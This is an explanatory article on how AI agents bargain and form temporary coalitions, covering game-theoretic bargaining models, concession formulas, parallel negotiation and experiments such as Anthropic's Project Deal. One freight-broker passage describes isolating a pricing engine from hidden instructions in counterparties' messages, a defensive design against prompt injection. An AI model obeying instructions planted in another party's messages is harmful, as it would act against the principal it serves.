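# How AI agents negotiate and form short-lived coalitions at machine speed

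## Agents that deal with one another: the background

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself. Most of today's agents run on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It reads and writes ordinary text and can also operate other software. Firms and individuals use agents to search, book and buy, and agents with different owners have begun to deal with one another. They may have to agree on a price, or they may find that their owners would do better by acting together for a while.

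Three imaginary bakeries, Alder, Birch and Cedar, can stand for the general case. Each needs 500 kilos of flour for the coming week and each has a buying agent. The local mill charges $1.00 a kilo for an order of that size. One morning the three agents find one another through a public directory and agree to place a single order for 1,500 kilos. They bargain with the mill's own agent, which comes down to 90 cents. The flour now costs $1,350 in place of $1,500, the agents divide the $150 between their bakeries, and the arrangement ends. The whole thing takes ten minutes, and the bakers, who are busy at the ovens, read about it afterwards. (Had only two bakeries pooled their orders, the mill's agent would have stopped at 94 cents for 1,000 kilos, a saving of $60.)

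An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Alder is the principal of Alder's agent, which has no duty to get Birch a good price. The idea is much older than language models. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) imagined an automated secretary that arranges a meeting with somebody else's secretary, human or automated, while properly representing its owner's wishes. They thought such a program would need to be able to compromise and make promises.

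To negotiate, the agents also need a protocol, a set of agreed rules for which messages an agent may send and what each message commits it to. Suppose the mill's agent writes "90 cents for 1,500 kilos". Depending on the protocol, this message might bind the mill for the next minute or only open the talks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in their 1996 paper *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compared a protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess. Those rules don't determine how a player picks the next move.

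These agents operate in a multi-agent ecosystem, an open setting where agents of many principals meet, deal and compete without a common manager to complain to when one of them behaves badly. A company that runs its own team of agents is in a different position, because it can put one agent in charge of assigning the work. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, describes two programmers whose coding agents can both edit the same files. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither programmer has authority over the other's agent. Competing firms whose agents must divide up scarce supplies are in the same position. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that the agents can come from different developers, run on different models and serve different objectives, which leaves no natural central point of control.

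### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff function for each. A payoff is the value a player places on an outcome. For the bakeries, the simplest payoff is dollars saved, but if Alder also cares about getting the flour before five in the morning, its payoff should include that. An agent can only pursue the payoff that its principal has managed to describe to it.

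A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do at every point where a choice may come up. For example, "ask for half the saving, accept a third if the others hold out for two minutes, otherwise buy alone" is close to a strategy.

A simpler case without Cedar shows how payoffs depend on strategies. Alder and Birch can save $60 between them if they agree on how to share it. Each bakery's agent must demand either $20 or $40 without seeing the other's demand. If the two demands total $60 or less, each bakery gets what its agent asked for. Otherwise, there is no joint order and both bakeries pay full price. The table gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second.

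| | Birch's agent asks for $20 | Birch's agent asks for $40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent asks for $20** | 20, 20 | 20, 40 |
| **Alder's agent asks for $40** | 40, 20 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The two cells of the table where one agent asks for 20 and the other asks for 40 are equilibria. The agent asking for 20 would wreck the deal by asking for more, and the agent asking for 40 would lose $20 by asking for less. The cell where both ask for 20 is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its demand to 40 and get it.

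So there are two stable outcomes, and Alder and Birch prefer different ones. The agents can't tell from the table which to choose. If each pursues the outcome it prefers, they end in the bottom right-hand corner with nothing. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks its demand at random, asking for $40 half the time. Against an opponent who plays that way, either demand brings $20 on average, so neither agent has a reason to change. But the deal then falls through one time in four, although any deal would have left both bakeries better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) includes in its definition of the subject the possibility that rational players can produce outcomes none of them intended.

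The rules of the encounter matter a good deal. If the agents can also ask for $30, an even split becomes an equilibrium, because an agent that asks for more breaks the deal and one that asks for less gets less. The two lopsided equilibria remain, so the new rule makes a fair outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied how to design such interactions, whereas most earlier researchers had studied how to program a computer for a given interaction.

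A situation like the one between Alder and Birch is called mixed-motive because the parties gain by agreeing but disagree about how to share the gain. Chess is pure conflict, since whatever one player wins the other loses. Two people who have lost each other in a crowd have only a common interest, which is to pick the same meeting place. Most dealings lie between these extremes, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960. The Nobel Prize background paper on the 2005 economics award, which he shared, credits him with turning attention from chess-like games to the mixture of common and conflicting interests in almost all decisions that involve several people.

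The flour order is mixed-motive in two ways. The bakeries and the mill both want the sale but disagree about the price, and the bakeries want the discount but disagree with one another about the $150. An agent that is very good at finding joint gains may still be poor at getting its principal a share of them, and one that always holds out for the largest share will often end up with no deal.

### From fixed messages to ordinary language

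Computer scientists began to make programs negotiate around 1980, at first to divide up work. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) had the parts of a distributed system negotiate which of them would do each task. The parts all served one purpose, and for several years nearly all research in the field assumed the same of its agents. Rosenschein and Genesereth named this the "benevolent agent" assumption and dropped it. They pointed out that real-world agents have their own goals and will not necessarily help one another, but that their goals seldom conflict completely. Even enemy vehicles on a battlefield might both gain by avoiding a fight for the time being.

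In Rosenschein and Genesereth's scheme, each agent submits a list of the outcomes it would accept. If one outcome appears on every list, it becomes the deal; if several do, a fair arbiter picks one. All the agents must then carry out the deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth proved that it is always rational for an agent to list its own best outcome. They also proved that, if the other lists are already fixed, the agent can leave off every outcome that is no better than what it could get without a deal. Alder's agent would therefore list the splits that save Alder money and omit those that leave it paying $500 as before. The proof depends on promises being binding, and someone has to make them binding for three bakeries that met a few minutes ago.

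Over the next decade, researchers paid more attention to open systems, in which agents arrive and leave all the time. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted protocols to be efficient, meaning that no agent could have got more without another getting less. They also wanted them to be stable, meaning that no company would have a reason to rebuild its agent with a more manipulative strategy. Stability matters most in an open system, because every newcomer may bring a strategy that nobody there has met before. The two aims can conflict. When the agents had to declare how much their goals were worth to them, and could lie about it, the stricter of two mechanisms was more stable and the more tolerant one was more efficient.

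The agents of this period were simple by today's standards. Their designers wrote the strategies by hand, often as a formula for how fast to concede as a deadline approached, and the agents exchanged offers in a fixed format. Researchers compared such strategies in a regular contest, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Its organisers defined in advance what every outcome was worth to each side, according to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Around 2000, several groups were designing agents that would form temporary buying clubs to get volume discounts, almost exactly as in the bakery case. Few online markets took up group buying, though. *Trust as the Basis of Coalition Formation in Electronic Marketplaces* tentatively attributes this to the lack of face-to-face contact, which left buyers unsure which strangers to trust, a problem that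 better bargaining formulas would not have solved.

Negotiating agents began to use language gradually. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues trained models to haggle in sentences over a small set of items, and in 2022 a system that joined a language model to a planning program reached human level at Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. General-purpose language models then let people set up a negotiating agent by describing the job in plain words. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that such an agent can back up an offer with reasons and try to persuade, which the older ones could not do. The mill's agent may now add that the harvest was poor and that another buyer is waiting. Alder's agent then has to decide whether to believe it, a problem that did not arise when messages could hold only a price and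 a quantity.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare the two generations of agents. A classic agent works from explicit beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer can inspect. A language-model agent's behaviour results from its training and instructions, and the same instructions may produce different behaviour on different occasions. Using ordinary language lets it handle unforeseen situations but also allows the misunderstandings that formal languages were meant to prevent. Bădică and colleagues also report a complaint from within the older field that developers have mostly tuned language models to answer users' requests and have seldom trained them to deal with other agents.

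Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought game theory suited computers better than it suits people, because a program's strategy exists in full before play begins. That was true of the agents they had in mind, but not of language-model agents, whose strategies nobody has written down, not even their principals. The only way to find out what such an agent will do in a negotiation is to run the negotiation, preferably many times.

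Meanwhile, companies have been building the connections that let such agents reach one another. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to use outside tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard way for one agent to discover another and pass tasks to it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A and that some, including PayPal, use it where agents make real transactions. The figure does not show how many of these organisations have agents that bargain.

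Albayaydh and Zhao's main point is that the standards leave out the rules of bargaining. A2A fixes how messages travel and how a task moves from one stage to the next. It has no rule to ensure that two agents who could both gain from a deal will find it, or that neither will end up worse off than with no deal. It is therefore only part of a protocol in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's sense. *MPAC* goes further and treats A2A as a tool for delegating work, of no use when no one has the authority to delegate. Albayaydh and Zhao read A2A more generously, as a standard that competing principals can already use to negotiate, even though it lacks bargaining rules.

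Agents now deal with strangers. OpenClaw, a free agent framework released in January 2026, let people use agents that could check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these agents had no prior register of acceptable counterparties. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports that Mastercard launched a service in June 2026 for agents to complete transactions among themselves. The flour order would need both the open web and a means of payment, and both now exist, although an agent can pay another without bargaining or forming a coalition with it.

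### Two meanings of "short-lived"

A coalition is a group of agents with separate principals that act jointly under an agreement and divide the result. The bakeries' coalition lasts ten minutes, until the mill has confirmed the order and each bakery has its share of the saving. All three know from the start that it will end then. It would be odd to call this coalition unstable, since it lasts as long as anyone needs it.

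Suppose that in the sixth minute, before the order goes in, the buying agent of a large hotel offers Birch a place in a bigger order that would save it $65. Birch's agent leaves, because an even split with the other bakeries would have saved Birch only $50. Alder and Cedar no longer qualify for 90 cents. They can still buy 1,000 kilos at 94 cents, which saves each of them $30 instead of $50, or they can spend time looking for a third partner. This coalition is also short-lived, but it breaks up before its work is done.

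A record of which agents worked together and for how long might not distinguish the two cases, but they call for different remedies. When coalitions end because the task is done, the useful improvement is to make them easier to set up, and nobody has reason to want them to last longer. When they end because a member got a better offer, the trouble may be how the members divide the saving (the theory's test, the core, is whether any subgroup could do better by leaving) or that nothing binds members to their agreement. Making coalitions easier to set up could then do harm, because it also makes the next offer easier to put together. Not every departure is a loss overall, though. Birch gained $15 by leaving, and the hotel presumably gained something too, while Alder and Cedar lost $20 each.

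An agent that expects its coalition partners to stay until the order is placed can turn down other offers and commit its principal's money early. If it expects them to leave for a slightly better offer, it will keep looking for other offers while it negotiates, and its partners will do the same because they can reason the same way.

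## How two agents bargain

Before three bakeries can share a discount, someone has to negotiate it with the mill. Most bargaining theory starts with a simpler case of one seller, one buyer and one object. Suppose Cedar wants to sell a second-hand scale and Alder could use it. Cedar's agent may sell for $40 or more, and Alder's agent may pay up to $100.

These limits are the bakeries' reservation values, the worst terms each will accept before walking away. The prices from $40 to $100 form the bargaining range. Any price inside it leaves both bakeries better off, and their combined gain is always $60, so the price only determines how they split it. If Cedar wanted at least $110, there would be no range, and the best the agents could do would be to find that out quickly.

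The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Here Cedar keeps a scale worth $40 to it, and Alder keeps its money.

### The Nash solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash looked for a rule that would pick one outcome from every bargaining problem of this kind. He set four conditions. The rule must never pass over a deal that both parties would prefer. It must treat parties in identical positions the same way. Its choice must not depend on the units in which a party measures its gain. And its choice must stay the same if outcomes it did not pick become unavailable. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It multiplies the two parties' gains over the disagreement point and picks the outcome with the largest product.

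For the scale, the product at price p is (p − 40) × (100 − p). It is largest at $70, where each side gains $30 and the product is 900. At $80, the seller would gain $40 and the buyer $20, and the product would be 800.

Suppose another buyer offers Cedar $60. Cedar's disagreement point is now $60, because that is what it gets if the talks with Alder fail, and the product becomes (p − 60) × (100 − p). The solution rises to $80. Cedar gains $10 from an offer it never accepts, which is a good reason for an agent to collect other offers before it starts to haggle.

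The even split depends on both sides valuing each extra dollar equally. Suppose Alder is so cautious about losing the deal that its satisfaction grows only with the square root of its gain. The rule then gives $80 even without the second buyer, so Alder's caution costs it as much as Cedar's outside offer would have.

### Offers, counter-offers and the effect of speed

Nash's rule specifies an outcome but not how two parties would reach it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. A player who refuses a proposal makes the next one, after a delay that makes the surplus worth less to both. The discount factor d sets the size of this loss. With d = 0.9, a dollar received in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

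Any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) gives an example in which both players expect a certain split and refuse anything less. But some of these refusals are bluffs, because a player who expects 50 cents in the next round should take 46 cents now if 50 cents later is worth only 45. Only one division remains if we rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the moment came.

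To find it, let x be the share that the first player keeps when proposing, and y the share that the second player keeps when proposing. The second player can always refuse and get y one round later, which is worth d2·y now. The first player has to leave that much and can keep the rest, so x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning y = 1 − d1·x. Putting one equation into the other gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

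The first proposer gets 0.526 of the surplus when both discount factors are 0.9, and 0.5025 when both are 0.99. Vidal points out in *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution* that the players agree in the first round. Each can work out how later rounds would go, so neither has a reason to wait.

Machines can exchange offers so quickly that it hardly matters who goes first. Suppose the two players lose fractions r1 and r2 of the surplus per hour of delay, and offers come a small fraction of an hour, g, apart. The discount factors are then close to 1 − r1·g and 1 − r2·g. In the formula, the numerator becomes r2·g and the denominator very nearly (r1 + r2)·g. The g cancels, so the first proposer gets about r2 / (r1 + r2), almost the same share as that player would get by going second. If both sides lose 10% an hour, moving first is worth 2.6% of the surplus at one offer an hour, but less than 0.001% at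 one offer a second.

In this limit, the split depends only on the two sides' relative impatience, which speed does not reduce. If delay costs Alder three times as much as it costs Cedar, Cedar gets three-quarters of the $60 and the price is $85. The impatience belongs to the principals rather than their agents, so a bakery with one day's flour left will get a poor price through any agent if the mill knows its stock is low.

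*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected the two approaches using two models. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other, because they fear that the talks will break down. In both, the result approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, provided the modeller chooses the right disagreement point.

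This proviso matters for Cedar's outside offer. If each refusal carries a small chance that the talks collapse and Cedar has to sell for $60, the disagreement point is $60 and the price is $80, as before. But if Cedar can take the $60 whenever it likes, and the talks otherwise go on, Alder's agent can ignore the threat, because Cedar would get $70 by staying. Only an outside offer above $70 would raise the price, and only to the level of that offer. Alder's agent therefore needs to know how the talks could end, as well as what the other buyer has offered.

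Rasmusen derives an even split in a different way. In his model, toughness can cause negotiations to break down, and the party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough.

These results all assume a negotiation with no fixed last round. Suppose both sides lose 10% an hour, exchange an offer every second and must stop after ten minutes, and both know that the mill's agent will make the last offer. Working backwards, the mill can expect about 99% of the surplus, because at the last offer the other side would have to choose between almost nothing and nothing. People often refuse such lopsided offers, and a principal could instruct its agent to do the same. Still, a fixed closing time gives a large advantage to whoever makes the last offer, and faster messages don't remove it.

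With three players, the model no longer gives a single division. Ray describes an arrangement in which any player who departs from the expected division ends up with nothing. If a dollar in the next round is worth more than 50 cents now, this punishment can sustain many different divisions, including wasteful ones. Rubinstein's formula can therefore describe how the bakeries bargain with the mill if they negotiate as one buyer, but it can't determine how three bakeries share $150.

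### Conceding by formula

Rubinstein's players know each other's discount factors, but agents that have just met usually know very little about each other, perhaps not even whether a bargaining range exists. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings faced this problem in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, where agents for British Telecom bargained over the steps in preparing a customer's quote. They argued that an agent can't find the best deal for both sides when it doesn't know what the other side wants, but it can at least have a sensible way of making concessions.

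Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, set out several families of such rules. The best known depends on time. An agent begins with an opening price and moves towards its limit, which it reaches at the deadline T:

offer at time t = opening + (t/T)^(1/β) × (limit − opening).

The number β sets the shape of the curve. Suppose Alder's agent opens at $40 with a limit of $100. Halfway to the deadline, it offers only $41.88 if β = 0.2, because it makes most of its concessions late, but $92.23 if β = 5, because it makes most of them early. In both cases it offers $100 at the deadline. An agent accepts as soon as the other side's offer is at least as good as the one it was about to send.

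Sierra and colleagues proved that two agents are certain to reach a deal if their ranges overlap and both follow time-based rules with the same deadline. But a time-based rule is easy to exploit once the other side recognises it. Cedar's agent could concede nothing until the last moment and collect $100. To protect against this, Faratin and colleagues offered rules based on imitation. If a buyer goes up by £2, from £10 to £12, an imitating seller comes down by £2, from £25 to £23. However, two imitators may keep bargaining for ever unless something else stops them.

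These formulas are still useful now that language models can negotiate in sentences. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a system for freight brokers, who buy haulage from trucking companies and may negotiate thousands of rates a day. For each load, a pricing model supplies a floor, a target and a ceiling, and the formula above moves the broker's offer from the floor towards the target. The system sets β to 3 divided by the percentage gap between floor and target. A 15% gap gives β = 0.2, so the broker holds out, while a 1% gap gives β = 3, so the broker concedes early because holding out would gain little. A language model, if the broker uses one, only turns the offer into a message. The trucker's messages never reach the pricing engine, so persuasion or hidden instructions in them cannot influence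 it.

Fuel prices can change suddenly during a negotiation, which changes the target. A new curve might then produce an offer below the last one, which a trucker would take as bad faith. To prevent this, the system finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there. If the last offer is above the new target, the system keeps that offer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system in 115,125 simulated negotiations over invented loads. One comparison was between the formula and a language model with 20 billion parameters that set the prices itself. The language model reached agreement in 69.6% of negotiations and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they did reach agreement, the formula saved the broker 69% of the distance between ceiling and floor, and the language model saved 64%. If we count failed negotiations as no saving,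 the figures are about 44% for the formula and 45% for the language model.

The language model and the formula earned this in different ways. Against truckers programmed to hold out, the language model closed 33% of deals and the formula closed 4%. The language model also went back on an earlier offer 2.6 times per negotiation, which its instructions did not forbid, while the formula never did. So the reasons to use the formula are its low cost, its consistency and the ease of checking it, rather than better deals. In the runs against truckers played by language models, the broker's messages came from templates, so those runs did not test how well a language model would write them.

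### Many sellers at once

A human buyer can hold one or two conversations at a time, but Alder's agent can run copies of itself and approach ten mills at once. If the talks are independent and each has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one agreement is about 0.89. For m independent talks that each succeed with probability q, the chance of at least one agreement is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

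*Parallelism or Concession* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) calculates how many talks a buyer should run at once and what maximum price it should set for all of them. In the model, the buyer needs one item and has time for a single round of talks. Running more talks lets the buyer hold out for a lower price in each. In the main example, with 20 sellers whose lowest acceptable prices average 1, a buyer with one negotiator does best with a maximum of about 1.04. With 13 negotiators, the best number, the maximum falls to 0.65. Each seller then accepts only 16% of the time, but the buyer still gets the item in 90% of cases.

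Each additional negotiation helps only if all the others fail, so its value shrinks fast. If each has a 20% chance of success (q = 0.2), the first adds 20 percentage points to the overall chance of success and the tenth adds fewer than three. Each negotiation also costs something to run. With ten negotiations at q = 0.2, there is a 62% chance that two or more sellers accept, and the buyer then has to cancel orders, pay for them, or accept damage to its reputation with some sellers. Xu and Zhu compared policies across 1,944 combinations of market conditions. Always using one negotiator earned 61% of the best policy's profit, and always contacting every seller earned 86%.

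Sellers' prices often move together, which hurts the buyer far more than the running costs do. If wheat is expensive, all ten mills may refuse for the same reason, and the figure of 0.89 is then much too high. In a market with strongly related prices, a plan for 14 talks that assumed prices were independent earned 0.042, compared with the 0.519 it would have earned if they were independent. A planner that accounted for the relationship opened only four talks, offered more in each, and earned 0.169.

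Xu and Zhu's results also depend on having only one round. If a buyer can try again immediately and loses almost nothing by doing so, approaching sellers in turn is at least as good as talking to them in parallel, because the buyer stops at the first agreement and never holds two. Fast agents therefore need parallel talks less than slow ones do. If a talk takes two seconds and the order is due in an hour, Alder's agent could work through a long list of mills one by one. This would also reduce the load on the mills' agents, which may have trouble keeping up if every buyer contacts every mill.

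### Why some good deals fail

So far the obstacles have been practical ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that there is a more basic one, which no bargaining protocol can remove while the following premises hold:

- One seller has one indivisible object, and one buyer may buy it for money.
- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself. About the other side it knows only which values are possible and how likely each is.
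- The two values are independent, so neither side can learn anything about the other's value from its own.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, and any value within them may occur. Nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal makes sense.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Both sides act in their own interest and will misstate their values if it pays.
- Taking part is voluntary. A side that expects to lose, given what it knows about its own value, can stay away.
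- There is no subsidy. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Under these assumptions, no set of rules can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The reason is that giving both sides an incentive to be honest takes more money than the trade produces. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains this with a scheme in which both sides report their values to an outsider. If the buyer's value is higher, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both may as well be honest. But if Cedar, the seller, values the scale at $40 and Alder, the buyer, values it at $100, Alder pays $40, Cedar receives $100, and the outsider has to supply the other $60. The scheme has to give each side the full $60 gain, but the trade produces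 only $60 in total. The outsider could charge a fee for taking part, but a buyer who puts a very low value on the scale expects to gain almost nothing and would stay away.

In the standard example, each side's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the best possible scheme, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A simple game achieves this result. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller who values the scale at $40 asks for $51.67 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they miss a deal worth $20. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail this way, but each is worth less than $25, and the scheme still captures 84% of the possible gains.

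Without any bargaining, a protocol that fixed the price at $50 and asked both sides whether they wanted to trade would capture 75% of the possible gains in the standard example. Even the best bargaining adds only nine percentage points to that. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price loses at most half of the gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

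### What faster or more open agents could change

Speed by itself doesn't get around the theorem. Ausubel and colleagues note that it also covers bargaining over time if both sides discount at the same rate, so making a thousand offers a second can't improve on the 84%. Fast agents might even do worse. The best scheme requires both sides to walk away when their prices don't meet, although they can often tell from those prices that a deal would have benefited both. Agents that can start again a millisecond later will be tempted to do so. If each side expects a second try, it has less reason to make a serious first offer, and the scheme stops working.

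Openness looks more promising, since the trouble comes from hidden values. Two agents might let each other inspect their instructions, or show them to a trusted program that reports only whether a deal is possible. The program would have to check what the agents report, because the theorem already allows for a confidential go-between and the parties lie to it. Even with that check, the temptation to lie would pass from the agent to its principal. The program could confirm that Alder's instructions contain a limit of $70, but Alder may have written $70 while being willing to pay $100.

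Public information about costs could help more. If everyone knows that the scale is worth at most $60 to Cedar and at least $65 to Alder, a fixed price of $62 works every time and neither side has to reveal anything. The theorem applies only when there is real doubt about whether a deal is worth making, and there may be little doubt about ordinary goods with well-known prices. It may also fail when the two values are related, for example when the same harvest affects both sides.

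Open systems can also bring in more traders. Ausubel and colleagues report that, in a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers and a price that balances their stated demand and supply, the loss shrinks with the square of the number on each side, so doubling the traders cuts it to about a quarter. The restriction to a single buyer and a single seller may be the easiest premise for agents to drop, because they can find more counterparties with little effort. However, the result applies to a common market, not to many separate negotiations. Adding only buyers is also not enough when everyone's values come from the same distribution, because a lone seller still gains by holding out for more than the object is worth to it.

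*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that the parties care only about their average money gains. It shows that full efficiency is sometimes possible if people want the object more as they get richer and if private information does not affect their preferences too strongly. Both conditions depend on the principals' preferences, which neither speed nor openness would change.

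A platform that hosts the agents could, in principle, pay the subsidy. In the standard example, it would have to pay about $17 per encounter on average, which is as much as the trades themselves are worth. A platform that wants to make money would rather take a share of the gains than add to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the most profitable scheme for a broker when buyer and seller can trade only through it. In this example, the broker allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $50, which blocks three-quarters of the worthwhile deals and eliminates half of the possible gains.

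Another way out is to agree on a scheme early. Some schemes are fully efficient and need no subsidy, but some parties who already know their own values would expect to lose by joining. Two firms that trade often could sign up before they know what each future order will be worth to them, when both still expect to gain on average. Cedar and Alder cannot do this because they already know what the scale is worth to them.

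## How well language-model agents negotiate

Bargaining theory assumes that players know what they want and can calculate. A language-model agent works from its principal's instructions, which are often a few sentences long, and it sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. Researchers have therefore had such agents negotiate with one another many thousands of times, mostly over prices and in one case with real goods.

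### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that the company ran among staff at its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers became the instructions for their own agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents met in a Slack channel, where software gave them turns at random. On its turn, an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary English without a fixed protocol, and they never asked the people they represented for approval.

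In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. They rated the deals close to 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The company ran three copies of the market alongside the real one, with the same people and goods but no real exchange. In the real market and one copy, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. If people had chosen their own models, those who picked the better one might also have owned better things or asked for higher prices, and a simple comparison would have mixed those effects with the model's. Because models were assigned by chance, the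 same person, with the same goods and instructions, could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another. A consistent difference in results therefore points to the model.

| Effect of having Opus 4.5 rather than Haiku 4.5 | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
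| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets. A better agent improved the price for a buyer or seller by 12 or 13% of the $20.05 average. In the most striking case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. But Anthropic cautions that although the models were assigned at random, which sales took place was not random. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of the price difference comes from that rather than harder bargaining.

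If buyer and seller both move to the stronger model, the price hardly changes, because the two price effects almost cancel out. Much of what one person gains from a better agent is therefore money that someone else loses.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants gave Haiku's deals an average fairness score of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and ranked the two results side by side. Seventeen preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus's for the difference to stand out from chance, so this is weak evidence that nobody could tell. Still, in an ordinary market they would not have seen the other result.

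Some employees had asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one, but this also made no significant difference. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had named higher asking prices in their interviews, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to about $1. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one of them bargained throughout as a cowboy down on his luck.

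The market's participants had little reason to deceive one another's agents. They were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, they were spending its money, and they would see their trading partners again at work. The two models also came from the same family, so the price differences are weak evidence of how Claude would do against another company's model.

### What a weaker agent costs

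A gap between models had already appeared in simulations with more expensive goods. For *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including phones, cars and houses, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs. Buyer and seller agents then bargained over 50 of these products, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Nine models each played both roles, ranging from GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models to GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the best of early 2025.

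Zhu and colleagues estimated how much money the weaker agent loses by comparing 39 negotiations in which every pairing had reached a deal, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. Weak buyers paid a strong seller 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weak sellers got 7 to 14% less from a strong buyer. A seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price, because its costs stay the same. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% price cut removes 70% of the profit.

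The seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model changed it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Project Deal found nearly equal effects on the two sides, so the imbalance may be due to the set-up or to the older models. When six Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters negotiated with one another, the larger ones generally got better prices in both roles.

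In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts when the seller did not know what type of buyer it faced. More capable models realised more of the possible gains and were less likely to sign a contract that left them worse off than no deal. However, they took about three rounds to agree, while an ideal bargainer would have needed between one and one and a half. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) reports that Yale researchers compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, but it does not name the models or the winner.

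### What instructions can do

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested whether careful instructions still matter when everyone has the same model. In their competition, 278 people wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In the final round, each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, about 120,000 of them in that round.

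For the chair, the agents negotiated only the price. The lease and the job offer had several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so the agents could trade concessions and both do better. A landlord who cares most about the length of the lease might accept a lower rent to get the length they want. The judges scored each agent on how much it won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, what impression it left on the other agent, and how few messages it needed.

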